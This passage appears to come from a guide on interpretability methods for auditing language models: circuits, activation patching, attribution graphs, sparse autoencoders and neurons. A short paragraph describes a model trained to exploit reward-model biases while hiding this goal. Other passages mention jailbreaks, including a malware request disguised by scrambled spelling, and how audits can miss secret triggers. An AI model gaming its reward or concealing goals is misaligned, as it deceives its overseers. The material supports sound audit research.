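3. The induction head's key at "Sally" contains what the previous-token head added there, so it matches the query, and the head attends to "Sally".
4. The induction head's value and output matrices copy "Sally" to the current position and raise its logit.

The mechanism doesn't depend on what the words mean, so researchers can test for it with random tokens. They give the model a random sequence followed by the same sequence again, and check whether, during the repeat, a head attends to the token that followed the current one the first time and raises that token's logit.

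Much larger models show signs of similar mechanisms. Csordás and colleagues subtracted one layer's output from the input of each later layer in Llama 3.1 70B and measured how much the later layer's own output changed at later tokens. Only scattered pairs of layers showed strong effects, and the layers in a pair were not always close together. Induction heads would produce this pattern, though the test does not identify individual heads.

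### Scoring parts by patching

For most behaviours, researchers don't know in advance which heads to test, so they search with activation patching. In the classic example, *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", and the score is the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

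The search needs a clean prompt, such as this one, and a corrupted prompt with a different answer, such as the same sentence with "Mary gave a drink to" at the end. The researcher runs both, then reruns the corrupted prompt with one head's output copied from the clean run. Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the clean prompt, −1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 after the patch. The patch then recovers

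(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted) = (2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 75%

The researcher repeats this for every head and position and averages the scores over many pairs of prompts. The scores are not shares of a total, since two heads can each recover 75%, and a patch that raises the difference to 3.5 recovers 112.5%.

The result also depends on the direction of the copy, as two simple cases show.

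| How two heads produce the answer | One head's clean output copied into the corrupted run | One head's corrupted output copied into the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| Either head is enough | Full recovery | No loss |
| Both heads are necessary | No recovery | Full loss |

An auditor who patches in only one direction will therefore miss either the backups or the parts that work only in combination.

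Patching a head's output also mixes the head's direct effect with its effects through other heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to separate them. It changes the head's output only along chosen paths, for example to the logits or to another head's query, and holds the other attention heads at their original values. This let them trace the circuit backwards from the model's output.

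### The indirect-object circuit

GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, gives the right name a higher logit than the wrong one in 99.3% of these sentences, with an average difference of 3.56. Path patching to the logits identified three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) that strongly increase this difference. These "name movers" attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. In a test of their weights, the name they received was among their top five outputs more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

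The name movers attend to "Mary" and not to "John" because four heads in layers 7 and 8 change the name movers' queries to reduce attention to "John". These four heads depend on other heads that detect the repetition of "John", some of which are induction heads. The repetition detectors mainly pass on the position of the first "John". Altering only this position information did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four heads, while altering only the name did less than 8% as much.

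The induction heads therefore do a different job here than in the "Aunt Sally" example. They supply a position that later heads use to avoid a name, so a label that fits a head in one task can mislead in another.

The full circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. Two of the heads lower the logit of the right name, perhaps to limit the loss when the model is confidently wrong. Another eight are backups that compensate when the name movers are removed, an instance of self-repair. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%.

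The circuit analysis kept the MLPs in place. Removing any single MLP except the first did little harm, but removing all the later ones together left the model unable to do the task. So the 26 heads move the names around, but they cannot do the task without the MLPs.

### Attribution graphs

Heads are coarse units, and Sharkey and colleagues point out that a single head, like a single neuron, often has several unrelated functions. In *Circuit Tracing* (March 2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic present a method that traces circuits through features instead of heads. They train a sparse dictionary, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's MLPs. Each feature takes its input from the residual stream at one layer and can add to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones.

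Putting the transcoder in place of the MLPs gives a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts, which were prompts that the original got right with less than 80% confidence.

A replacement whose output differs this often can't explain the original model, so the researchers correct it separately for each prompt. At every layer and token, they add an error term equal to the real MLP output minus the transcoder's reconstruction. They also fix the attention weights and normalisation factors at the original model's values. The corrected version then gives exactly the original output, but the corrections guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two work the same way.

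With these quantities fixed, each feature affects later ones in proportion to its activation. The edge from feature s to feature t is

A(s→t) = a_s · w(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s and w(s→t) is its effect on t per unit of activation. The edges into a feature add up to its total input. Suppose a feature that promotes "Austin" receives 2.0 from features for Texas, 1.0 from features for capitals and 0.6 from error terms. One sixth of its input then has no explanation, and the researchers cannot trace it further back, because error terms have no incoming edges.

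A full graph can have millions of edges even for a short prompt. Pruning keeps the nodes and edges that most influence the output, directly or through other nodes. It typically removes nine tenths of the nodes and loses a fifth of the explained behaviour. A completeness score measures how much of the input to important nodes comes from features still in the graph. For one prompt about an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. The researchers then group related features by hand, which makes the graph readable but adds their judgement to it.

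### Dallas and the rabbit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using 30 million features. Given "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph shows Dallas features activating Texas features, which combine with features for capitals to promote "Austin". It also shows a direct connection from Dallas to "Austin".

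The researchers tested the graph by changing features in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, left the features for naming a capital largely unchanged, and made the model name other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features taken from a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

So the model composes this answer at least partly in steps. Csordás and colleagues found no sign that questions with more steps use more depth. The two results are compatible because a model with both a chain and a shortcut may not show a clear delay, and one well-chosen prompt gives little evidence of how often the chain matters.

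The other case is a rhyming couplet. Given the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Haiku writes a second line that ends in "rabbit". In the graph, this word traces back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the line end in "habit" instead. Changing the same features at other tokens had no effect on the last word. When the researchers added features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 other poems, the next line ended in the chosen word 70% of the time. But they found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the transcoder lacks some features or because the model does not always plan.

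Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published cases as successes, but say that even these capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved.

"Aunt Sally" is one of the failures. The graph connects the earlier "Sally" to the output "Sally" but doesn't show why the model attended to it, because the method takes the attention weights as given. The graph therefore omits the first three steps of the induction mechanism. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends the graphs to explain attention patterns as well.

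The graphs also fail on some inputs that matter for safety. When a user disguised a malware request with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms. The graphs also omit inactive features by default, so they can miss behaviour that depends on suppressing a feature.

Auditors outside Anthropic can now make these graphs for open-weight models using software the company released with *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, which hosts an interface for viewing the graphs, has published replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

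### Smaller circuits through sparse weights

Another approach is to train a model whose circuits are easy to find. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) describe such models from OpenAI. After each training step, they keep only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero.

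They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when they fixed every part outside it at its average activation. These circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as the circuits in ordinary models with the same overall loss.

One circuit determines whether the model closes a string with a single or a double quotation mark. In the first layer, one MLP neuron detects any opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single marks. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value, so it finds the opening mark and copies its type. The circuit uses nine of the 41 connections between its main parts and the rest of the model.

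*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in weight-sparse models can be explained individually, which is not true of ordinary models.

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the most capable models. To study an existing model, they train a sparse one alongside it, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. In an early test, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the ordinary model. The ordinary model then became much more likely to produce the other type.

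### Splitting the weights of an existing model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, leave the model as it is and split up its weights. The work comes mainly from the interpretability company Goodfire. They write each weight matrix approximately as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each piece, or subcomponent, measures how strongly its input points along v_c and writes a proportional amount of u_c. A separate network estimates each subcomponent's importance at each token, from 0 to 1. Training keeps these estimates low while requiring the model's output to stay roughly the same when the unimportant subcomponents are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination. This includes combinations an optimiser picks to change the output as much as possible.

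They applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The model uses about 10,000 subcomponents, of which an average of 205 matter at any one token. In the attention layers, subcomponents usually span several heads. This suggests that a circuit made of whole heads, such as the one for indirect objects, may divide the computation in the wrong places.

### Is there only one circuit?

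Wang and colleagues tested whether their circuit was the only one that fits. Ablating everything outside it except the MLPs changed the average logit difference by 0.46, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. But a simpler circuit, without the backup heads and the heads that lower the correct name's logit, came within 0.1 of the full model, so on faithfulness alone it scores better despite being less complete.

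Their completeness test addresses this problem. It removes the same set of heads K from the circuit C and from the full model M, then compares their average logit differences, F:

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

Suppose a model contains two separate circuits, either of which produces a logit difference of 3 by itself. A researcher who finds only one of them will measure perfect faithfulness. But if K is that whole circuit and is removed from both the explanation and the model, the explanation scores 0 while the model still scores 3. The gap of 3 shows that the explanation is missing a circuit.

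The 26-head circuit did well when Wang and colleagues removed random sets or whole classes of heads, and the simpler circuit did badly. But both failed when they searched for the most damaging sets. The gap for the 26-head circuit reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. The model therefore uses parts that neither circuit includes.

The sparse models provide better evidence that a circuit is unique. Removing only the circuit severely harmed their performance, which rules out a complete backup elsewhere. Bushnaq and colleagues' method also partly addresses the problem. If two parts cancel each other, removing both is harmless, so a simple test would classify them as unimportant. The method classifies both as important because removing either one alone changes the output.

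### The score depends on the ablation

Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced activations with their averages instead. Every sentence in their test set repeats one name. Averaging over that set would have preserved information about the repetition, so the heads that detect it could have looked unnecessary. To avoid this, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three different names.

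Bushnaq and colleagues give figures for one model under several kinds of ablation. The last column shows how far into training the original model was when it had the same loss as the ablated one.

| What the researchers switched off | Loss | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, in the original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| Nothing, in the decomposed model | 2.72 | 82% |
| A random part of each subcomponent, up to the limit its importance allows | 2.84 | 27% |
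| Every subcomponent with an importance of zero | 2.94 | 12% |
| Every subcomponent with an importance of 0.5 or less | 3.02 | 8% |

When an optimiser chose the ablation, the average KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 nats after 20 steps, 3.84 after 80 and 25.3 after 160. The same decomposition can therefore look excellent or useless depending on how the ablation is chosen. Bushnaq and colleagues reply that complete robustness to such attacks may not be desirable, but they don't claim that 160 steps is an unfair test. Gao and colleagues accept that average ablation is an imperfect measure and call for a variant of causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with those from other inputs that the explanation treats as equivalent.

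Attribution graphs have a similar weakness. Ameisen and colleagues found that the graphs predict fairly well how strongly ablating one feature affects another, with a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same change in the corrected replacement model and the original model, the effects were similar one layer later but diverged over further layers. In their case studies, they tried interventions at several layers and used the one with the largest effect, so a successful intervention is a less demanding test than it sounds.

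### Does a circuit hold on other prompts?

The indirect-object circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, so Wang and colleagues repeated the other name too, by adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day". GPT-2 small then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the rate was 0.4%, so the extra sentence itself was not the cause. The circuit correctly suggested this weakness, but the original analysis did not fully cover how the model failed. The heads that suppress "John" now also attended to the second "Mary", a pattern absent from the original prompts.

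Lindsey and colleagues compared attribution graphs for prompts asking for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Of 27 features they had labelled multilingual, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. Features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt still made the model produce synonyms in all three languages, although the researchers had to raise them to six times their normal strength. They regard the measured overlap as a lower bound, because a dictionary can split one concept into several features active on different prompts.

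The best evidence that a circuit can predict behaviour on new prompts comes from a sparse model that closes a list with either one or two brackets. Its circuit averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens. Two open brackets give an average of 0.2 over 10 tokens, but only 0.05 over 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would close a long nested list with one bracket instead of two, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same error.

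### What a circuit gives an auditor

A circuit gives an auditor a causal explanation of one behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues examined a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known biases in reward models (networks that score answers during training) and to keep this secret. One bias favoured poems that end with a verse about the poem itself. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for these biases, the probability that the model would start such a verse fell from about 48% to 12%.

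The same model recommended chocolate as a soup ingredient, another behaviour that the biases reward. In this case, most of the support in the graph came from ordinary cooking features. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but an auditor would know from the graph that the behaviour also has a separate pathway, which could remain after a fix aimed only at the hidden goal.

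When judging a claimed circuit, an auditor should ask which prompts were used to find it, what the researchers replaced the ablated parts with, and whether they searched for the sets of parts whose removal does the most damage. A successful prediction on a new kind of prompt is stronger evidence than a high faithfulness score on the original prompts.

A circuit covers only the prompt and output that someone chose to explain, so a behaviour that no prompt has triggered has no graph. Surveying many prompts is also slow. Lindsey and colleagues say it usually takes one to two hours to understand the overall picture in a successful graph, not counting follow-up experiments. Even at one hour each, 1,000 prompts would take about six months of full-time work and, at their success rate, explain about 250 of them.

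Finding nothing suspicious is therefore weak evidence of safety. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous mechanism, and the method would detect such a mechanism a quarter of the time, with no false alarms. After a search that finds nothing, the chance is still 0.075/0.975, or 7.7%. Lindsey and colleagues warn that their own method would probably miss the computation that matters for safety.

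## Separating concepts that share the same dimensions

Attribution graphs use features as their nodes, so they depend on a dictionary that splits each activation into concepts. According to the superposition account, such a dictionary may be needed because a model may represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions. Since 2023, researchers have built these dictionaries mainly with sparse autoencoders. They have found many readable features this way, but later tests give auditors good reason not to treat a dictionary as a complete list of what a model represents.

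### How much interference a model can tolerate

Suppose a model assigns each feature a random direction in a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. The dot product of two random unit vectors averages zero and has a typical size of 1/√4096, or 1/64. If every active feature has strength 1, a later part of the model that reads one of them with a dot product receives 1 from that feature and roughly plus or minus 1/64 from each of the others. These errors have random signs and partly cancel, so k other active features produce noise of about √k/64.

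| Other active features | Noise, against a signal of 1 | Inactive features that read above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.11 | About 3 in a million |
| 200 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 1,000 | 0.49 | 16% |

The noise depends much more on how many features are active at once than on how many are stored. A model could therefore store a million features in these 4,096 dimensions and read them fairly reliably if only about 50 are active at a time.

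Training can also find better arrangements than random ones. In the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues, a matrix W compresses a list of feature strengths x into fewer dimensions, and the network reconstructs the list as

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

With two features, one dimension and no offset b, the network can either keep the first feature and drop the second, or store both in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. Storing them in opposite directions lets the network recover either feature perfectly when it is active alone, because ReLU removes the negative value that it causes in the other. If both are active at strength 1, they cancel and the network loses both. When each feature is active 10% of the time, the average squared error is 0.10 for dropping one and 2 × 0.01 = 0.02 for storing both. When each is active 90% of the time, the errors are 0.90 and 1.62, so dropping one is better.

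Elhage and colleagues found that their networks switch abruptly between such strategies as features become rarer or more important. The toy models in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) represent nearly every feature either fully or hardly at all, and they represent frequent features better than rare ones.

### Three claims under one name

Discussions of superposition often confuse the claim that the residual stream represents more features than it has dimensions with claims about the stream's individual coordinates. Those coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole stream and adjust the weights to match without changing the model's output. A single coordinate therefore needn't mean anything, whether or not there is superposition.

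A separate claim is that an MLP represents more features than it has neurons. The nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons. But if there are more features than neurons, some neurons must respond to several features.

The remaining claim is the observation that many neurons, called polysemantic neurons, respond to unrelated things. Superposition would explain them, but so would simpler causes. Suppose two neurons represent only two features, with activations of (1, 0.5) for "cat" and (0.5, 1) for "car". Both neurons respond to both concepts, but there is no superposition, and inverting a two-by-two matrix separates the concepts exactly. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, note that neurons can become polysemantic incidentally,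 and that even an untrained network may have polysemantic neurons.

A polysemantic neuron is weak evidence of superposition, because simple mixing of features across neurons can also produce one. A linear map can undo simple mixing, but recovering more features than there are dimensions also requires exploiting the fact that few are active at once. Superposition in the residual stream doesn't show that MLP neurons are unreadable, and researchers still disagreed in 2026 about how often they are.

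### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that takes an activation x and rewrites it as a sum of a few directions:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

Each number in z is the strength of one dictionary entry, and the corresponding column of W_dec is that entry's direction. Training minimises

E[‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁]

The first term penalizes reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the strengths multiplied by λ, which pushes most of them to zero. Without this penalty, a dictionary with more entries than dimensions could reconstruct the activations in infinitely many ways.

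The penalty also makes the strengths too small. If a single entry of length 1 should have strength a but is given strength z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz, which is lowest at z = a − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, a true strength of 1 becomes 0.9, and any strength below 0.1 becomes 0. Later designs limit the number of active entries more directly. For example, TopK keeps the k strongest, and JumpReLU learns a threshold for each entry.

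Researchers have to choose the dictionary size, the sparsity and the layer. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a standard 32 entries per dimension, which gives 73,728 entries for Gemma-2-2B and 131,072 for Llama-3-8B. A larger dictionary often splits one broad concept into several narrow ones, and it can also leave gaps in what the broad entries cover. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) explains that an entry for words that start with L may fail to activate on "lion" because a more specific entry already covers that word. An auditor who relied on the general entry would miss such words.

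For sparsity, Korznikov and colleagues tried averages of 80 to 320 active entries per token, while Heap and colleagues mostly used 32. Fewer active entries are easier to inspect but leave out more of the activation. The choice of layer matters because a standard SAE describes only the layer it was trained on.

### The early evidence

*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) and a study by Bricken and colleagues the same year applied sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to small transformers. The features they found included recognisable ones, such as features for DNA sequences and legal terminology. By the end of 2024, researchers had trained SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4 and several open-weight models. Some hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to verify safety properties, for example that the model would never lie.

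In an early practical use of SAE features, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks and colleagues stopped a classifier of professions from relying on gender, without using examples labelled by gender. Marks later acknowledged that deleting gendered words also worked well, which suggested the task was easier than it had first seemed.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so Korznikov and colleagues generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. BatchTopK, a variant that applies the limit across a batch of inputs, recovered only 3 of the 3,200, although it explained about 67% of the variance. When some features were much rarer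 than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% and the three other designs recovered 7–9%. Nearly all the recovered features were the most frequent ones.

This test is harsh because twenty active features in 100 dimensions produce noise of √20/10 = 0.45, almost as much as 1,000 do in 4,096 dimensions. But TopK's near-perfect score shows that recovery was possible in the simpler setting, so good reconstruction does not mean that an SAE has found the right features.

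Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with some parts held at or near random values. In one version, every direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. When a language model predicted an entry's activity from a description, this SAE scored 0.87 and an ordinary SAE scored 0.90. The constrained SAE scored 0.69 against the ordinary SAE's 0.72 for detecting a concept with a single entry, and 0.73 against 0.72 for changing one fact about a subject without disturbing others.

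These directions are only partly random. A vector with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to that start, while two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02. When the researchers kept the directions completely fixed, explained variance fell from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the fact-editing score fell from above 0.7 to about 0.6 in another. Single entries still detected concepts just as well, probably because some of the tens of thousands of entries match any given concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the usual metrics, not as a verdict against SAEs.

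### Readable features in models that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues replaced the weights of Pythia models, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, with random numbers and trained SAEs on the resulting activations. For each SAE, a language model wrote descriptions of 100 entries, then used each description to judge which marked words in a text activated that entry. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random weights. As a control, the researchers gave the trained model a fresh random vector for every token, and the scores dropped almost to chance.

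A likely explanation is that text is already sparse, since any particular word is rare, and random layers largely preserve that structure. An entry that activates on one word is easy to describe even if the model has computed nothing. But entries from the trained models became less tied to particular tokens in later layers, while those from the random models stayed specific to one or a few tokens.

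The result doesn't hold for every model. The gap between trained and random weights was larger in the smaller models, and Heap and colleagues cite earlier studies of one-layer transformers and chess models in which trained weights clearly scored higher. Even so, a readable label is weak evidence that a dictionary entry reflects learned computation. An auditor can check a dictionary by training another on a copy of the model with randomised weights and looking for abstract entries that appear only in the original dictionary.

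### Different dictionaries from the same data

If an SAE found a model's true features, training it again should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs, each with 32,768 entries, on an MLP in Pythia 160M. The SAEs differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the entries one to one across the two SAEs to maximise similarity. They counted a pair as shared if the two directions that detect the feature had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and the two that reconstruct it did too. Only 42% of entries were shared. For an SAE with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%.

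Adding more runs only slowly reduced the share of entries unique to one dictionary. With nine SAEs on the Pythia model, about 35% of the entries in a given dictionary still appeared in none of the others. Many of these had clear meanings. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted its activity with a score of 0.865. A single run therefore misses features that another run would find.

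The instability depends on how the SAEs are designed and trained. SAEs with the original ReLU and strength penalty shared more features than TopK SAEs did, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU dictionaries on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of features were shared. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, but not a universal list of features.

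### Google DeepMind's test on harmful requests

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs help with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user prompts. The team compared SAEs with a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of an activation's entries, using weights learned from labelled examples. They expected probes built from a few SAE entries to ignore accidental patterns in the training data and so work better on new kinds of prompt.

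They used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with 4,046 prompts for training and 3,850 from other datasets for the final test. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, text designed to get around a model's refusals, and the final test used different jailbreaks from the training set. Some harmless prompts contained harmful text with an innocent instruction, such as repeating it in capital letters.

On the new prompts, the linear probe scored above 0.999, where the score is the chance that a random harmful prompt ranks above a random harmless one. A probe using one SAE entry could not fit even the training data. A probe using about 20 entries fitted the training data but did clearly worse than the linear probe on the new prompts. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap. Part of the problem was that the SAE's reconstruction x̂ lost information. A linear probe trained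 on x̂ instead of x scored 0.048 lower on the new prompts, so it ranked about 1 in 20 pairs wrongly.

The SAE did help the researchers clean their data. One of the entries that best separated the two classes detected question marks, which worked because only the harmless examples contained questions. Removing such patterns also helped the linear probe, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs.

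*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, from the same year, tested SAE probes on many datasets, including cases with scarce or mislabelled data. The probes sometimes performed best on individual datasets, but adding them to a set of ordinary methods brought no consistent gain. In *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, the same researchers report that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a stronger baseline.

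Marks objected that the DeepMind experiment does not test whether an SAE decomposes activations correctly. Even a perfect decomposition might not generalise better than a linear probe, because human labels for harmful intent need not match any simple combination of the model's concepts. Another commenter suggested that predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse, would be a fairer test. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, replied that the large gap still counts against SAEs, and that the team had changed course because of many disappointing results. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a shift from complete reverse engineering towards methods that the team can validate on concrete tasks.

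The strongest remaining defence of SAEs is the narrower claim that they can suggest concepts nobody thought to label, while a linear probe needs labelled examples of a concept. A 2025 paper cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) makes this case in its title, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*.

### Features that are not single directions

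A standard SAE represents each feature as one direction with a strength. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found features that need more than one dimension. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, for example, the representations of the days of the week form a circle in calendar order. They call a multi-dimensional feature irreducible if no rotation or shift splits it into independent parts or into parts that are never active together. Interventions on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that the models use circular representations to answer questions that require counting forward through days or months.

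An SAE can still reconstruct a circle, but it tends to use many similar entries to do so, and reading them one by one hides the structure. Engels and colleagues found the circles by grouping entries with similar directions, so the SAE was useful to them even though its single-direction assumption failed.

A later study, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026), tested whether points between two days on the circle represent anything, such as a time late on Monday. In Llama-3.1-8B, moving an early-layer activation around the circle changed the model's behaviour little near each day and rapidly between days. Mentioning a clock time shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering along the circle hardly affected the hour the model predicted, but steering in a different direction moved it by one to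 two hours.

So the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous dial. A dictionary with one entry per day could list these states but wouldn't show their order. An auditor who finds a neat shape in the activations should test whether the model uses the points between the known examples.

### Features of the activations or features of the model

Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* raises a more basic objection, which would apply even to an SAE that worked perfectly. It distinguishes features of the activations, which describe their statistical patterns, from features of the model, which are the units its computation uses. An SAE trained on one layer uses only that layer's activations, which may not contain enough information to identify the features of the model.

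Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, each as the sum of two unit vectors at right angles, one for colour and one for shape. An SAE with entries for red, blue, square and circle needs two active entries per object, with a total strength of 2. An SAE with an entry for each combination needs only one, with a strength of √2, or about 1.41. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations perfectly, so the sparsity penalty favours the combinations, even though the model's later layers use colour and shape separately. If an auditor then suppressed the "red square" entry, the model could still recognise red circles.

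In another example, an MLP uses ten neurons to approximate x². Only one direction in the ten-dimensional space of their activations affects the output. The output weights determine that direction, so it can't be identified from the activations alone. Activations can also contain patterns from the data that the model doesn't use. For example, if every input happens to lie on a complicated curve, an SAE may learn that curve in detail.

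Commenters on *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* replied that a person could still learn what the model represents from entries for "red square" and "red circle", and that interventions can identify features the model does not use. The Apollo researchers answered that neurons also contain all the information in some combination, and that the whole task is to find the right one. If finding it requires information about later computation, the activations alone are not enough. They agree that their examples are not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may".

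The objection therefore matters more when an auditor wants to explain or change a mechanism than when they want ideas about which concepts are present. The Apollo researchers suggest using several layers at once or decomposing the weights. Transcoders, which attribution graphs rely on, partly implement the first suggestion, though their basic form shares several of the same problems. The weight decomposition by Bushnaq and colleagues implements the second.

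### What superposition means for an audit

A single neuron can mislead an auditor. It may activate for a reason unrelated to the concept, or stay inactive when the concept is present because other neurons represent it. Suppose the texts that activate a neuron most strongly all concern lying. Before using the neuron to detect lying, the auditor should check whether it also activates more weakly on ordinary text, and whether it misses labelled examples of lying.

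A missing dictionary entry is weak evidence that the model lacks the concept. The SAE may have dropped a weak or rare feature, training from another random start might have found it, or the concept may exist only at another layer. The concept may also be too rare in the training text. A concept that occurs once in 10 million tokens appears only about 50 times in the 500 million tokens that Korznikov and colleagues used to train each SAE. A secret trigger phrase may not appear at all, in which case the SAE never receives the activations it needs to learn an entry for it.

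If an auditor has labelled examples of a concept, a linear probe takes less compute than an SAE and is probably more accurate. Without examples, an auditor can use an SAE to find concepts to look for, as auditors have tried on models with planted behaviours. Training several SAEs with different random starts is worthwhile. With labelled examples, an auditor can also test an SAE's dictionary by training one probe on the reconstruction x̂ and another on the remainder x − x̂. If only the second probe detects the concept on new examples, the model represents the concept but the dictionary does not capture it.

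## Deciding whether individual neurons can be read directly

Unlike SAEs, MLP neurons need no extra training, and their activations reproduce the MLP's output exactly. Many researchers turned away from neurons because so many looked polysemantic, but in October and November 2026 several groups argued that this was a mistake. The dispute is partly about whether to interpret a neuron by the text that activates it or by the content it adds to the residual stream.

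### What a gated neuron computes

In the lookup-table formula, a neuron compares its input with one key. Most recent models use gated neurons, which have two. For a normalised input x, the activation is

a = SiLU(g·x) × (u·x)

and the neuron adds a·w to the residual stream. Here g is the gate vector, u is the "up" vector, and w is the neuron's fixed output vector. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e^(−z)) is close to z for large positive inputs and close to zero for large negative ones. In between, it dips slightly below zero, to −0.28 at its lowest. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is strongly active, while u·x sets the sign when the gate is open.

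| Gate input g·x | SiLU(g·x) | Up input u·x | Activation a | Added to the residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.86 | 2 | 5.7 | 5.7w |
| 3 | 2.86 | −2 | −5.7 | −5.7w |
| −1 | −0.27 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5w |
| −1 | −0.27 | −2 | 0.5 | 0.5w |

In the first two rows, the gate is open both times but the neuron adds opposite vectors, so it promotes tokens in one case that it suppresses in the other. The two cases also occur on different text, because u·x must have a different sign in each. A gated neuron can therefore do two separate jobs, and a description that covers only positive activations may miss one of them.

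*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, describes a neuron in layer 28 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The neuron adds "John" when the prompt concerns either the password-cracking tool John the Ripper or the author of the fourth Gospel. Its gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it adds −w. An auditor who decoded w would get the opposite of the neuron's real effect. An existing automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John.

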